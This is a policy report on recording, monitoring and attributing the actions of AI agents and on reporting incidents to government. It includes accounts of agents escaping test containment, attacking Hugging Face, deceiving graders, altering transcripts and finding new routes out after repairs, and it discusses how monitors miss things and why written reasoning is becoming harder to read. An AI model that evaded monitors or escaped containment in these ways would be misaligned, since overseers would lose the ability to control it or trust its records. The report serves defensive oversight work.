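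Danielsson adds that AI could make markets calmer from day to day but extreme movements worse. Many firms buy similar systems from the same few suppliers, and each system may treat the others' trades as confirming its own forecast of trouble. If that is right, months without an alarm from agents that share a model would be weak evidence that they are safe. This argument is theoretical, however, and worried customers with phones were enough to cause the bank runs of March 2023.

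In other ways, authorities are better placed with AI than with banks. An operator can often switch off an agent, but supervisors have no such control over frightened depositors. Software can also log each step an agent takes, if somebody has arranged to keep the log, while a depositor's reasons for leaving may never be recorded.

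## Recording and watching what AI agents do

During an incident, an operator can search only the records it has kept. In slides on NIST's website, AWS (2026) lists evidence that its customers lack, including prompts and replies, the history of model versions and traces of an agent's decisions. Somebody also has to check the records while the agent is working, or the records will only help explain the damage afterwards. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) warns that many monitoring techniques are new and their limits are poorly understood.

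### Seven layers of records

Developers can record an agent's work at seven layers. The table applies each layer to the agent that switched off the cooling in 40 cold stores. The times are rough estimates and assume that the operator's software checks records as they arrive.

| Layer | What it records | In the cold stores | How soon it could raise an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and outputs | What people asked the agent to do, and its replies | The company had asked for lower electricity bills | Seconds after the reply |
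| Tool calls | Each command the agent gives to other software | 40 commands to switch off the cooling | Before a command takes effect, if software holds it for checking |
| Identity and credentials | The account behind each action | The commands came from the agent's account, not an engineer's | Seconds to minutes |
| Network traffic | Which machines exchanged data, when and how much | One machine contacted all 40 stores at 02:00 | Seconds to minutes |
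| Computing load | Use of processors and memory | Nothing unusual, since 40 short commands need little computing | Minutes |
| Written reasoning | The text a model writes while working through a task | Perhaps a plan to leave the cooling off until morning | Seconds to minutes, sometimes before the action |
| Internal activity | The numbers inside the model as it runs | Perhaps a sign that the model had registered the risk to the vaccines | Seconds, if the developer has a tool to read them |

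Prompts and outputs are the easiest records to keep, but they may not be kept for long. According to Darinor's *How to Build an Agent Audit Trail Before You Need It* (2026), a post on a technology blog, OpenAI by default keeps records of business customers' requests for 30 days, and under some contracts it keeps none. Anthropic found the false police tip at least 65 days after its model sent it, and could not have done so if it had deleted its own test records after 30 days. Even a complete log of prompts and outputs may not show what information the model was given or on whose authority it acted. Darinor recommends recording both in the harness, the software that assembles everything the model reads and passes on its commands.

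Tool calls are the layer closest to the harm, and the only one where a check can routinely stop an action before it happens. OpenAI's coding product has a mode in which a second model reviews commands that need special permission, then blocks the risky ones or asks the user. In preliminary experiments on records from the July incident, this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each session tested. A series of commands that each look harmless is harder to catch. The agents' first messages to one another went through a service for downloading software, using access that OpenAI had given them. A monitor has to compare many requests from many agents to notice that.

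Credential records led to the alert on 19 July, when OpenAI's security tool detected unusual use of accounts connected to that service. These records are also the best evidence of which agent acted, unless several agents share a credential. OpenAI had given many research workloads the same credential for the service, so its use alone could not identify the agent. OpenAI had stopped issuing the shared credential to new workloads in early July. AWS advises assigning every account that a machine uses to a human owner who understands both the technology and the business, so responders would also know whom to contact.

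Separate equipment produces the network records, so they do not depend on the agent's account of what it did. The alert on 27 June came from network monitoring, after an agent had probed many machines for open connections. But the equipment does not record why a connection was made, and it may identify only the last machine in a chain. When the agents reached the internet through the software service, the request would have appeared to the outside website to come from the service.

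Computing load is the least direct layer. It can expose an unauthorised copy of a model, because running a large model takes a lot of hardware. OpenAI's second warning, on 5 July, also came from computing load, after the agents' heavy use had crashed the software service. By then the agents had had administrator control of the service for almost nine days. Small workloads are hard to detect this way, and the copy that OpenAI found last, on 29 July, had little traffic.

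### Reading the model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, in text that developers call the chain of thought. This text can reveal an intention before there is any action to detect. OpenAI found that the agents in the July incident wrote quite openly about trying to deceive the software that graded them. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommends investing in monitoring this text, but warns that doing so misses some misbehaviour and that the opportunity might be fragile.

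By the end of 2026, a good deal of evidence supported their worry. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined two abilities that make a model's written reasoning less informative: solving problems without writing the steps down, and controlling what the written steps contain. Better basic training and some design changes improved the first ability. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results, and training on text written by other models could both increase the second. OpenAI calls its measures of these abilities imperfect but expects models to become harder to monitor as they grow more capable.

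Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tested models for UK AISI before release and found that many of the properties monitors rely on were weakening, some faster than expected. The agreement carries some weight because the three groups worked separately and two of them were describing a weakness in their own employer's products.

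*Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports new research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something is wrong. This is a serious limitation because operators need the written reasoning most when an agent's commands look innocent. The tool-call layer should catch obviously dangerous commands anyway.

The text may also be inaccurate. According to *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), a blog post about the outside review of the July incident, the reviewers found that agents had made small changes to about 7% of the transcripts evaluated. OpenAI says that none of the attempted alterations it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors receive. The two accounts may concern different copies of the records. Either way, an operator should keep one copy that no agent can write to.

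### Reading the model's internal activity

A model turns text into long lists of numbers and computes with them to produce its reply. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how models work inside, build tools that recognise patterns in those numbers. Such a tool might detect that a model is treating a situation as a test, even if the model never writes this down. Only someone who runs the model and has its weights can use these tools, so a customer or an authority would have to rely on the developer.

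Henry found no sign in either published report that anyone had read the internal activity of the main model in the July incident. The outside reviewers could not send the model questions. He concedes that the tools for reading a model's internal activity may not have been ready, since Google DeepMind's interpretability team wrote in December 2025 that most existing techniques worked poorly on large models doing long tasks as agents.

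On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's team announced that it had moved away from trying to explain models completely and towards work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey says that models may soon do more of their thinking without writing it down, which makes it more urgent to monitor their internal activity directly. Some of Anthropic's working monitors are based on translating that activity into text, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

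An official who receives such a reading during an incident should therefore treat it as a reason to look at the agent's commands and credentials. On its own, it would be weak evidence that a model meant to cause harm. It could be more useful after the incident, when investigators have time to test several explanations. Lindsey mentions that Anthropic already uses interpretability this way.

### What the federal practices add

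The October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA contains ten voluntary practices, the last three of which concern reporting. The agencies wrote them mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, but say the practices may also suit companies that only use such agents.

Practice 1 covers technical controls. Operators should give agents only the access their task requires, confine messages between agents to the intended channels, and send any necessary network traffic through a monitored gateway. These limits reduce harm and make monitoring easier. If an agent may contact only five websites, an attempt to reach a sixth is suspicious without further analysis, whereas somebody would have to judge every visit by an agent allowed to browse the whole web.

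The agencies also want operators to tell agents clearly what the limits of their task are, so that a monitor can check their actions against those limits. Clear instructions may also prevent some incidents. In OpenAI's experiments after July, models were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when run with the instructions and harness of its public products.

Under Practice 2, which is about preparing people, operators should decide beforehand which signs indicate an incident and give outsiders a way to report one. Johnson (2026) adds in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that the agencies encourage developers to let independent auditors assess their controls and monitoring.

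Practice 3 is to monitor for unexpected activity. NSA (2026) gives three examples: agents using networks without permission, moving sensitive data out, and exploiting flaws to break into systems. Traffic records may be enough to notice the first two, but a break-in through an approved connection may show up only in records of credential use or tool calls. An operator that monitors only one type of record will therefore miss some incidents.

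Practice 4 covers the monitors, which must work and be safe from the agents they watch. According to Johnson, the agencies caution against relying solely on AI systems to watch other AI systems. But Chris Painter, the president of METR, told Congress in October 2026 that developers rely almost entirely on AI monitors when testing models, because there is too much data for people to read. An operator can check a monitor by planting a harmless imitation of a breach and timing how long the alarm takes. The operator should also store the monitor's passwords where the agents can't get them, which OpenAI had not done with its security tool.

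Practice 5 is to collect, retain and analyse evidence. *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident*, the August proposal, calls for responders to secure the logs, record the model versions and document the full sequence of prompts and outputs. The log should also reveal any later change, because agents sometimes try to alter their records and a company may be tempted to edit its own.

A hash chain makes changes to a log detectable. Software calculates a short code, called a hash, from the text of each log entry and the hash of the entry before it. If somebody later changes entry 50, its hash no longer matches, and neither do the hashes of the entries after it. *Halo-record* (Zorz, 2026) describes free software that builds such a log for AI agents. The vendor runs the log but cannot edit it, and the customer can verify it.

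A hash chain gives the most protection if an outsider regularly receives the latest code, because the operator then cannot replace the whole log unnoticed. Each developer could send an authority one code an hour. The codes would reveal nothing about the log's contents, but officials who asked for the log months later could use them to confirm that it had not been changed since. They still could not tell whether the software had recorded everything.

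Under practice 6, operators mitigate and shut down undesired activity. The agencies want developers to have policies on when to take a model or test offline. Shutting a system down can destroy evidence held in its memory, so those policies should set out what staff must copy first and when the danger is too great to wait. When OpenAI took the compromised service offline on 5 July, it also preserved the service's storage.

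Under Practice 7, operators should verify and strengthen containment before agents resume work, and events at OpenAI that same week show how difficult this is. On 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed, but about 35 hours later the agents found another way out. Repeating an attack that worked mainly shows whether the repair has closed that route. A better check is to have a separate team look for new routes before the agents return. Johnson reports that the agencies also want executives to take part in decisions to pause or restart a project once they know the risks.

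### OpenAI's monitoring since July

Before the incident, OpenAI monitored models' written reasoning mainly where its own staff used them for coding, and gave less attention to research workloads such as ExploitGym. It has since extended monitoring to the training and testing of its most capable models, and aims to cover every workload in which a model has tools. The monitors check the available reasoning, the tool calls and the order of events for signs of deception, data theft, sabotage and attempts to bypass security.

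OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor flags something worrying. The most serious alerts page somebody at any hour, and the people paged are allowed to end the experiment. If they cannot conclusively show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also building a system to end a test automatically if nobody answers the page.

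If the pause rule had been in force on 19 July and the alert had been serious enough to page someone, staff would have had to pause the test by 12:33. That was about five hours before they began stopping it and more than two hours before the agents read the 956 secrets.

It is less clear that the rule would have helped on 27 June, because it would still have let staff continue if they had regarded hacking during a hacking test as a false alarm. OpenAI is working on a list of behaviours that staff must escalate, which includes attempts to get around a boundary. The list should leave less to the judgement of on-call staff.

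OpenAI claims that this monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the breach at Hugging Face. That would have been before 04:38 on 10 July, nine days earlier than the alert that eventually led responders to the test. Henry points out that this implies the monitoring was not running, rather than that it had failed.

A retrospective claim like this can show that the evidence was in the records and that software can recognise it. That is useful, because the agents might have left no readable trace. But OpenAI improved its detection tools after it knew what had happened, so the July records are not a fair test of them. OpenAI gives no false-alarm rate with the claim, and a monitor that paged staff about every hacking test would have caught the agents too. The claim also cannot show what staff would have done once paged.

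OpenAI could test the monitor more fairly by freezing its settings and letting an outsider run it on several months of ordinary work, mixed with incidents its designers had never seen. Johnson also names Google as a developer whose models got into outside systems during tests in 2026. If these developers exchanged their records, each could test its monitor on the others' incidents and publish the misses and false alarms.

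### How many false alarms staff can handle

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms when it looks for something rare. Suppose a developer runs 200,000 agent sessions a day and has one serious breach every ten days, or one in two million sessions. Its monitor catches 95% of breaches and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless sessions.

The monitor will raise about 1,000 false alarms a day and catch one real breach about every ten and a half days, so only about one alarm in 10,500 is real. If each alarm takes ten minutes to check, the work takes 167 hours a day. With six hours of checking per shift and 220 shifts a year per person, the developer needs about 46 people. Each of them would see a real breach about once every 16 months, and might well dismiss it after a year of false alarms.

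A second check before anyone reviews the alarms would help a great deal. In the table, it dismisses 98% of the false alarms but also 10% of the real ones.

| | One monitor | With a second check |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms reaching staff each day | 1,000 | 20 |
| Hours of checking each day | 167 | 3.3 |
| Alarms for each real breach | 10,500 | 235 |
| Breaches caught | 95% | 85.5% |
| Staff needed | 46 | 5 |

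The option in the second column needs five people, even though there is less than one person's work, because somebody has to be on duty day and night. The saving means the developer misses almost three times as many breaches.

These figures assume that the two checks make different mistakes. But a legitimate hacking test could set off false alarms in both a monitor that reads reasoning and one that watches the network. If the second check cleared only 80% of the false alarms, 200 a day would reach staff and the developer would need about nine people. Combining different layers is likely to work better than having two AI models read the same text, though the checks may still make some of the same mistakes.

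Staff can also start with the sessions most likely to go wrong. OpenAI found that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on their message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the message board the longer they worked. A developer could therefore first check alarms from long sessions and from sessions on unsolved tasks.

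Incidents involving many agents are easier to notice. Roughly 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. If a monitor had a 1% chance of spotting each one, and those chances were independent, it would miss all of them in about one in 1,100 such attacks. A developer worried mainly about large groups could therefore choose a less sensitive monitor and have far fewer false alarms. But independence is doubtful because the agents shared models and messages, so a monitor that missed one might miss them all.

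False alarms do more harm when the response is automatic. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) distinguishes monitoring after the event from measures that block an action. A false alarm in after-the-event monitoring wastes ten minutes of someone's time, but one that blocks an action interrupts legitimate work. If a developer applied OpenAI's pause rule to all 1,000 alarms in the example, and staff failed to dismiss 2% of them in time, it would pause 20 workloads a day. OpenAI limits the rule to its most serious alerts, which keeps the number of pauses manageable, but a mistake in grading an alert can then delay the response by hours.

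### What government should receive

An authority could get this information in three ways.

| | Continuous feed | Summary indicators | Access on demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| What officials receive | A copy of the records as they arise | A few counts every hour | The answer to a specific search |
| Speed | Immediate, if officials can interpret it | Within the hour | Minutes to days, depending on preparation |
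| Privacy | Officials hold everyone's text | Little exposure | Exposure limited to the search |
| Trade secrets and security | A thief could take everything from one place | Little to steal | The records stay with the developer |
| Main weakness | The same false alarms, with less context | Silent about anything the monitors missed | Somebody has to know what to ask |

A continuous feed would work like the Federal Reserve's payment records, which let it watch money leave Signature without asking the bank. But each payment has an amount, a sender and a receiver, while an agent's session may run to hundreds of pages, so the authority would need its own AI monitors. It would receive the same 1,000 false alarms a day as the developer, and its staff would know less than the developer's about which tests were meant to look alarming.

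Privacy is a strong objection to a feed from a developer's public products, because the government would receive what customers tell AI systems about their illnesses, lawsuits and business plans. The objection is much weaker for internal tests, which contain little or no customer data. Trade secrecy is a stronger objection there, because the records would reveal what unreleased models can do, and a competitor could train its own models on the reasoning written in them. Logs can also contain working passwords, as the agents' messages did in July, so each extra copy gives a thief another place to find them.

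Summary indicators avoid most of these problems. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three public ones, including how well people oversee the actions of AI agents. During an incident, an authority would need more frequent and more specific indicators. Each hour it could receive the number of agents running, the share that a monitor covers, the number of serious alarms, and how many of those alarms staff had not explained within 30 minutes. Knowing when the monitor last caught a planted test would help officials judge whether to trust a report of zero alarms.

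Indicators of this kind can alert officials only to problems the developer has noticed. In the July incident, they would have shown officials the two early alerts but no alarms between 8 and 19 July, when the agents did the most damage.

Access on demand can fill part of that gap when the first warning comes from outside. In the case of the attack on Hugging Face, officials could have given each developer the attacker's addresses and the stolen credentials and asked it to search its records for them. Software can search for an exact address in minutes, and a yes-or-no answer reveals very little about customers or unreleased models.

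Such a search is fast only if the developer has kept the records and both sides have agreed on the format of the request. To avoid a repeat of Signature's weekend, an authority could ask for a trial search every month and aim to get an answer within an hour.

People already inside the company could answer faster still. Anthropic plans to host evaluators from several outside organisations, who would verify its safety practices and report incidents, with access comparable to that of its own risk staff. They could examine sensitive records without copying them, as inspectors do at a nuclear plant. But Anthropic is offering this access voluntarily, so an authority could not count on it during a dispute with the company unless the law protected it.

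The most practical arrangement is probably for every large developer to send hourly indicators and hash codes, and to give officials rapid access on demand when something looks wrong. A continuous feed is justified only in a few cases, such as tests of hacking ability on unreleased models. Even then, officials could start by monitoring only the network layer. A list of the outside addresses that test agents contacted would contain no customer text and little about how the model works, and any unexpected address would be a reason to call the developer.

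## Joining reports from different organisations into one picture

Even a developer with complete logs sees only its own side of an incident. Suppose a travel company's agent, without being told to, starts resetting hotel guests' passwords so it can move their bookings. The email provider notices a few hundred extra reset messages, the hotel chain gets complaints about changed dates, and the developer sees one long session with many tool calls, so none of them has much reason to contact anyone.

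Someone with all three records could see that they describe one event, but would need a reason to pick them out of the thousands of other complaints and long sessions that day.

### What makes two reports match

The best reason for linking two reports is a shared indicator, a detail that would hardly ever appear in both by chance. A long random access key is ideal, and stolen credentials connected OpenAI with Hugging Face on 20 July. An internet address is weaker evidence, because thousands of customers of one cloud service may share it and an agent can switch to another. Similar methods are weaker still, since many attackers use the same tools.

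Companies may be reluctant to hand over keys and addresses for comparison. They could send hashes instead, and the receiving body would only need to check whether any hashes matched. This works well for long random keys but protects addresses badly, because the older type of internet address has only about 4.3 billion possible values, so a computer can hash them all and look for the match. The companies would have to mix a shared secret into each hash to stop outsiders doing this.

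If there is no shared indicator, an authority may be able to create one. Chocron and colleagues propose planting a "canary", a distinctive piece of text, where the agent will read it. It could be a made-up reference code in a customer support reply. The authority notes when the agent reads the reply, then asks the model's vendor to search its logs from around that time for the code. A match leads to the session and the account behind it.

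An operator who wants to hide can remove the code by rewriting everything before the model sees it. The authority would then use subtler canaries, such as the subject and layout of a web page, which the operator can't remove without making the agent worse at its task. In the researchers' tests, exact codes identified the right session almost every time when nobody was trying to evade them, and the subtler canaries still worked when someone tried to remove them.

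These searches depend on accurate clocks. Suppose a vendor handles 10,000 requests a second, and one request in a million fits the canary's description by chance. A five-second window contains 50,000 requests, so about one search in 20 would produce a false match. If the two organisations' clocks could differ by two minutes either way, the window would grow to four minutes and the search would produce two or three false matches. Leaving out the time zone is worse. In November, 3:30 p.m. in New York is 20:30 UTC, so a vendor that read 3:30 p.m. as UTC would search five hours too early.

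Canaries also work only while the agent is still reading content, so they can't be used once an incident has ended. The authority has to guess which vendors to ask, and some vendors keep no logs for certain customers.

### Giving agents identifiers

Attribution would be easier if agents carried identification. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposed identifiers that would link an action to an agent and to its user, its developer and the company running it. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) later suggested a separate ID for each instance, which is roughly one chat session. Two sessions with the same model can behave very differently, so an investigator needs more than the model's name. The ID could also carry other information, such as a record of past incidents. If an agent started other agents, their IDs could point back to it, so an investigator who found one could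 trace the rest.

The name an agent gives for itself proves very little, because anybody could have typed it. *How to Count AIs* (2026) imagines logs in which an intruder identifies itself as "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)", and asks whether anyone should conclude that Anthropic sent it.

Chan and colleagues consider an attacker who alters an ID on its way to the recipient, forges a new one, or attaches a genuine ID to a different agent. The encryption that websites already use prevents alteration. Digital signatures, codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check, prevent forgery. Preventing the third attack requires tying the ID to what the agent sends, and some standards for this exist. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) warns that attackers could still steal IDs, or use them to target particular agents and their users. But IDs would let a website block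 one misbehaving agent without blocking others.

IDs also raise a privacy problem, since an ID that named the user would let every website track that person. Chan and colleagues suggest that only government authorities might see the user's identity. They recommend limited experiments, mainly where agents make payments or contact people.

In 2026, investigators still mostly rely on older sources of evidence such as user accounts, server logs, payment trails and court orders. An access token identifies a customer to one service but not to the next. Chocron and colleagues consider these methods adequate for a single incident but too slow for large numbers of incidents, because each one needs its own investigation across several organisations. In its September policy brief, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, the research group GovAI was still asking governments to require more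 reliable attribution.

Some agents remain anonymous. In one of the ten incidents that Gomez and colleagues examined, a coding agent researched and publicly attacked a volunteer who had rejected its code. They list the agent's operator and model as unidentified.

### Models that anyone can download

Both IDs and log searches rely on a company between the agent and the outside world. If somebody downloads a model and runs it on their own machines, no vendor has a log to search, and that person can remove any ID. Chocron and colleagues exclude this case from their method, but they cover downloadable models that a hosting company serves to customers, because the host can keep logs like any other vendor.

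*Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) summarises a memo by the Citizens and Technology Lab, a research group at Cornell University, in response to New York's RAISE Act. The 2026 law covers models based on the money and computing power used to train them. Matias and Zhang argue that such thresholds cannot account for agents, and that the law should also consider how much autonomy an agent has, which tools it uses and where it works. They want reports from the whole supply chain, which would include the companies that build agents on a model and those that deploy them, because the developer of a downloadable model cannot observe incidents.

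So far, the evidence for concern comes mostly from research. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that models running locally could power a worm, which is a program that copies itself between machines. Their worm adapted its strategy as it spread. Tech Policy Press' *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* reports that Kimi K3, a downloadable model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, escaped its test environment, though it did not break into anyone else's site. If a worm ran its model on the machines it infected, there would be no customer account to trace, and only victims and network companies would have records.

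Reporting across the supply chain would help with legitimate businesses that use these models, but criminals would not file reports, and a small company may not know that its agent has done anything wrong. Matias and Zhang also warn that the RAISE Act gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting, and call for infrastructure that makes reports easier to file.

Authorities can limit the harm without knowing who is responsible. Chan and colleagues suggest that payment services could slow down transactions from agents that show no ID, without refusing them. An anonymous agent could then do less damage before somebody noticed it, though legitimate ones would also be slowed.

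### When small incidents add up

Even with perfect attribution, officials can miss a serious incident by judging each report separately. Gomez and colleagues tested this with a flowchart of eight criteria, assessed against the laws in force in April 2026. The first criteria are whether AI was a cause, whether the event is in scope, and whether it belongs on a short list for immediate escalation. The next cover causes shared with earlier incidents, the kind and severity of harm, cross-border spread, and irreversible damage. The last covers near-misses that reveal a weakness elsewhere.

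The flowchart escalated five of the ten incidents for international coordination, raised an alert for two and discarded three. It worked well on sudden, severe events such as a state-sponsored hacking campaign, but less well on harm that built up from many small events. OpenAI has estimated that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week, or 0.07%, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. A single conversation would fall below any threshold, and nobody could tell from it whether the AI had caused the harm. The flowchart escalated this case and the Grok deepfakes only after the criterion on shared causes had grouped the individual events.

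The researchers trace such failures to three layers: data (what anyone can detect), definitions (such as what counts as one incident and how to score its severity), and the triggers for officials to act. A gap in an earlier layer disables the later ones. For instance, a rule to escalate when three developers report the same fault is useless if nobody collects reports from all three.

The study is small, and the researchers accept that other assessors might have classified some incidents differently. Its severity scores are also less clear-cut than the flowchart suggests. When the team used numerical descriptions of severity, neither the deepfakes nor the psychological harm reached the escalation threshold in any single category. The reports had to be grouped, but someone still had to judge that the total was severe.

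The researchers propose monitoring ongoing harm with tolerances, a method borrowed from finance. Banks expect some fraud every week, so they escalate when losses rise beyond a set tolerance. An authority could likewise look for an abnormal change in the rate, severity or distribution of a particular harm. Developers would first have to agree on categories of harm, then count cases continuously, and only then set tolerances.

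The same method can reveal an incident spread across several companies. Suppose three developers each normally receive 20 reports a week of agents making unauthorised payments. If the reports are independent, the standard deviation is about 4.5 for each developer and 7.7 for the three together. If alarms are set at three standard deviations above the normal count, a developer would raise one at 34 reports, and a body that received all three counts would raise one at 84. If each developer had 29 reports in one week, none of them would raise an alarm, but the body would, because the total would be 87.

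A tolerance detects change, so it can make a high but steady level of harm seem acceptable. The authority would also need a fixed limit for harms it already considers too common.

### When unrelated incidents look connected

In November 2026 the US government faced the opposite problem. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) lists seven outages at large organisations between 11 and 17 November. Four particularly worried politicians and the public.

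| Date | Organisation | What failed | Explanation given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 November | Microsoft | Email and other workplace tools worldwide | A hidden defect in a network fix that it had been rolling out since the summer |
| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation agency | Radar and radio links at 17 of 22 regional control centres | A flood of data on an old network, with excess traffic from two sites |
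| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | Customers' transactions, which were delayed | A software bug that affected internal hardware |
| 17 November | NSA | An internal network for classified messages | Problems during routine maintenance |

Counting outages cannot show whether they are connected, because the number expected by chance depends on which organisations are included. Suppose 500 organisations are big enough to make the news, and each has a serious outage every two years. Seven or more would fail by chance in about one week in five. With only 200 such organisations, that would happen about once every five years. Reporters may also have started covering smaller outages after the big ones made the news, which would raise the count.

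The companies and the government said there was no evidence of a link or a cyberattack. On 17 November, Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the outages "completely unrelated", according to ABC News' *National intelligence director says no signs of cyberattack amid tech outage concerns* (2026). An FBI official told a congressional hearing the next day that its cyber teams had been involved in the investigations from the start and had found no malicious activity. But Matishak (2026), in *Trump administration officials size-up a bad stretch for tech*, reports that Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin had earlier said on television that AI may have caused the FAA's outage. At the hearing, Mullin said he was "98 percent confident" that no adversary was involved. By then the outages had set off panic buying, according to Mathis (2026) in *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?*

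Outages can have a common cause even when there is no sign of an attack. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, blamed the NSA's outage on security patches for PHP, a programming language behind many websites. AI had helped to find the flaws that the patches were meant to fix. If AI makes everyone patch in a hurry, outages could cluster even if none of them causes another. But the evidence for this is weak beyond the NSA. Microsoft's defective fix dates from the summer, before the PHP alert in October, and the FAA's trouble followed work on its own telecoms equipment.

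An authority could have tested for a connection within hours by asking each organisation for the same five records.

| Record | What would suggest a connection | What emerged in November |
|---|---|---|
| Changes in the three days before the failure | The same update or supplier | Different changes at Microsoft, the FAA and the NSA |
| First part to fail, with the time in UTC | The same part, or failures spreading in sequence | Different parts, on different days |
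| Unfamiliar addresses, accounts and credentials | One that appears in two organisations' logs | The FBI found no malicious activity |
| Agents with access, and their commands | The same model, task or command | Microsoft said its outage did not stem from AI or agents |
| Effect of undoing or isolating the latest change | The fault continues anyway | The FAA's network settled once its contractor blocked two sites |

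If officials had asked for these records after each outage, they would have had three sets ready when the NSA's network failed, and only one new set to compare with them. They could then have listed the records they had checked and the ones that were missing. Such a list is easier to assess than "98 percent confident".

Authorities would not have had to wait for a full explanation to decide whether the FAA's outage was connected to Microsoft's. The contractor, L3Harris, had been installing a new router at one of the two blocked sites (Halldale, *FAA Statement on Nationwide Ground Stop*, 2026). Flights resumed at 8:15 p.m., less than five hours after they stopped. The companies and officials were still giving different accounts more than two weeks later, but the differences matter little for that decision. On 30 November, L3Harris blamed two incompatible types of router (Hanson, *New ground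 stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*, 2026). The next day, the FAA's head blamed a bad installation and a flaw in a fibre-optic line (MPR News, *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router*, 2026). The equipment maker, HPE, said its device "did not fail" (Burke, *L3Harris Technologies*, 2026).

Mullin also planned to ask companies to warn customers before large upgrades. If the companies told the authority too, officials could keep a calendar of planned work and check an outage against it within minutes. The calendar would have to stay confidential, because it would show attackers when systems were likely to be fragile.

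### Who should receive the reports

Thirty organisations would need 435 separate links to compare records directly with one another, but only 30 if each connected to a central hub. *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024) proposed a voluntary national hub for AI incident reports. Four kinds of body could run such a hub.

| Hub | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security agency | Can compare reports with secret intelligence and bring in the police | Companies may tell it less, and it may neglect harms that are not security threats |
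| Sector information-sharing centre | Members can exchange details informally before they are sure of them | Victims and developers outside the membership are left out |
| AI institute | Can test whether a model really behaves as a report describes | Usually set up for research and testing, not for emergencies at night |
| International channel | Can match reports from different countries | Governments may withhold sensitive details |

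The case for a security agency rests partly on experience. In Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026), a former head of CISA describes how the agency's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative got competing technology companies to share sensitive information about threats. The article proposes that AI developers and security officials hold a weekly council to look for patterns in incidents and near-misses. Weekly meetings would be far too infrequent during a fast-moving incident, but they could help officials recognise one when it starts.

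The AI industry already has the beginnings of a sector centre in the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers. The Future of Life Institute (2025) describes an agreement among the Forum's members to share information on exploitable flaws, threats to their models and dangerous capabilities, but says it is unclear how they use it. As described, the agreement does not clearly cover a developer's own agents attacking an outsider, which is what happened in July.

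Government AI institutes have the best understanding of the models. According to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), OpenAI wants the US government to strengthen its institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, as the main body for evaluating the most capable models. Britain's institute, UK AISI, has already uncovered incidents itself. It reported that an agent using an Anthropic model tried to insert malicious code into open-source software and then hide what it had done.

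The security agency looks like the best choice for the first hours. In both July and November, the urgent work was comparing credentials, addresses and recent changes, which security staff already do. Specialists from the AI institute could join them to interpret an agent's behaviour. The institute is better suited to tolerance-based monitoring, which depends on careful definitions and rarely needs an answer the same night. But involving two bodies could split the evidence again, so one should receive every report and automatically copy it to the other. The receiving body should also be able to ask developers to search their records.

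International arrangements are at an earlier stage. The Future Society (2026) reports on expert discussions about which institutions would be needed for serious AI incidents, building on the OECD's work on monitoring and reporting. National hubs could start more simply by exchanging hashed indicators and phone numbers that are answered at night. These exchanges would have been useful in July, when OpenAI notified EU authorities of the attack on Hugging Face. According to GovAI, Californian officials said the attack fell below their state's threshold for mandatory reporting.

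## Notifying government: channels, deadlines and protection for those who report

California and the EU could respond differently to the attack on Hugging Face because they define a reportable incident differently. The table shows the main rules that governments had adopted for developers by December 2026.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises such a risk | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury | The state's emergency office, or a suitable police or public safety body for 24-hour reports | Date, why it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use |
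| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Essentially the same | 72 hours | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services | Date, why it qualifies and a short description |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental rights law | Without undue delay | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Relevant information and possible corrective measures |
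| EU code of practice, a voluntary way to comply with the Act | The same harms, and serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other harms | As above | Harm, chain of events, model involved and response |
| White House demand, October 2026 | Security incidents involving a company's models | Immediately | Federal officials, through a process still under design | Not specified |

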